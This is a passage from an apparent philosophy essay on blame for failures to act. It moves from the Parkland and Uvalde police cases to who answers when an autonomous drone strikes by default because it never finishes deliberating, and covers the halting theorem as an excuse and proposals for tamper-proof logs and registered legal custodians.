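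The prosecution argued that Peterson had decided to protect himself, and the defence argued that he had taken a sensible position in a confusing situation. Neither side's main argument was that he had been unable to decide. He may have been undecided for some of the time, but the jury didn't have to determine whether he was, because an officer can fail to make a reasonable effort either by choosing to hide or by hesitating.

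The prosecution and the defence both treated him as a responsible agent. The charges made sense only if he could have been expected to do better, and the defence excused his conduct mainly by saying he didn't know where the gunman was. The acquittal doesn't show that he was morally blameless, because jurors may have doubted that he was legally a caregiver or found the evidence about what he knew too weak. The fathers of two of the murdered students still blamed him after the verdict.

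Blame is even harder to assign when many people fail to act. At least 370 officers went to Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, during a shooting in 2022, and 77 minutes passed before a team confronted the gunman. Prosecutors charged only two officers. A jury acquitted one, Adrian Gonzales, in January 2026, after his lawyers argued that three officers who arrived seconds later had a better chance of stopping the gunman (Newsday, 2026). The other, former school police chief Pete Arredondo, has a court date in 2027 (Evans, 2026, *Uvalde school shooting*).

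### Who answers for a machine's default action

Many people contribute to what a machine does. When Passamonti's drone strikes because it never finishes deliberating, the blame could fall on its designer, its operator, the drone itself or nobody.

The designer is an obvious candidate, since they let the old order stand and could have added a cut-off with a safer default action. This is a case of tracing, so it raises Vargas's problem about knowledge. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible when such a system does harm that nobody foresaw. But a designer may foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose tests show that one deliberation in 100,000 never ends, and a fleet of drones will carry out two million deliberations a year. The designer should expect about 20 failures a year.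 If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is

e^(−20) ≈ 2 × 10^(−9)

or about two in a billion. A designer who knows this and still chooses a dangerous default action can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The case against the designer is much weaker if careful testing had found no failures and there was a sensible cut-off.

The operator may be to blame if they could see that the drone was stuck and had time to cancel the strike. Often they will have neither the information nor the time. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes this as a general problem with replacing human decision-makers. People who hand decisions to machines that learn give up control and often don't know what the machines will do, so they seem to fail both of the traditional conditions for responsibility. However, they do control whether to hand over the decision. A commander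 makes a blameworthy choice if they send out a drone without first asking what it does when it can't decide.

The machine could be responsible only if it were a suitable kind of agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems could qualify under the same conditions as companies. The system must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments. It must have the information it needs to make them, or be able to get it. And it must have control over which option it takes. None of these conditions requires the system to always reach a decision. A drone might meet all three on most missions but lack control on the one where it got stuck. It would then have an excuse for that strike and still be a responsible agent.

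Courtenage starts from similar conditions but doubts that machines can meet the control condition. Designers determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses, which he compares to secretly manipulating a person. The objection doesn't apply to companies, because their choices depend on human members. He allows that a machine with a very loose design might have enough freedom to be responsible. Passamonti's drone could be a partial exception, since it learned its principles from data instead of having them written in.

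It is also unclear what holding a machine responsible would involve. Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* that AI systems are too unlike people to bear the same sort of responsibility, but that our practices of holding others responsible can adapt to include them. Holding a drone responsible might mean correcting it or withdrawing it from service, but the victims' families would probably want a person to answer as well.

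List's practical proposal avoids some of these difficulties. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (Da Silva, 2022) explains that List would allow AI systems to act in high-stakes settings only if they are moral agents or someone has agreed to take on liability for what they do. Da Silva thinks the first option demands too much, because building moral machines is hard and there are other ways to check their quality. He thinks the second works only by applying existing rules for assigning responsibility to groups. If a machine fails to decide, the second option could let victims get compensation without anyone having to settle whether the machine is a moral agent.

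Sometimes nobody is to blame. If the designer tested the drone properly and chose a sensible default action, and the operator had no way to intervene, the deaths may be an accident. But people with something to hide can also call a harm an accident.

### A theorem as an excuse

Englert and colleagues warn that if an autonomous weapon broke the laws of war, the government responsible could misuse the halting theorem to call the incident an unfortunate but "*provably* unavoidable exception". They also predict that some users will want such weapons because it is hard to trace an attack to anyone.

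The theorem usually fails as an excuse. It doesn't imply that a particular robot had to fail on a particular night, and the drone that circles through its three commitments has an ordinary fault. The theorem doesn't explain that fault, so by Cyr's test it excuses nobody for it. Even if a real mathematical limit kept a drone from reaching a decision, the limit wouldn't explain why the drone fired without one. The drone would have fired because a person chose firing as its default action.

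A mathematical limit can still be a valid excuse. If engineers give a circuit so long to settle that they expect one failure in a thousand years, and it fails in the first month, they can fairly say that no design could have removed all of the risk. They still have to show that the remaining risk was reasonable and that the circuit failed because it didn't settle in time.

To make such claims checkable, Englert and colleagues propose that every robot carry a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, digitally signed so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. A log of the drone's deliberation could show whether it decided to strike or was still deliberating when the old order took effect. They also want every robot to have a registered legal custodian, like a car's registered keeper, who would answer for any offence it committed. The custodian might have to pay for the harm even if the log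 showed that nobody was to blame.
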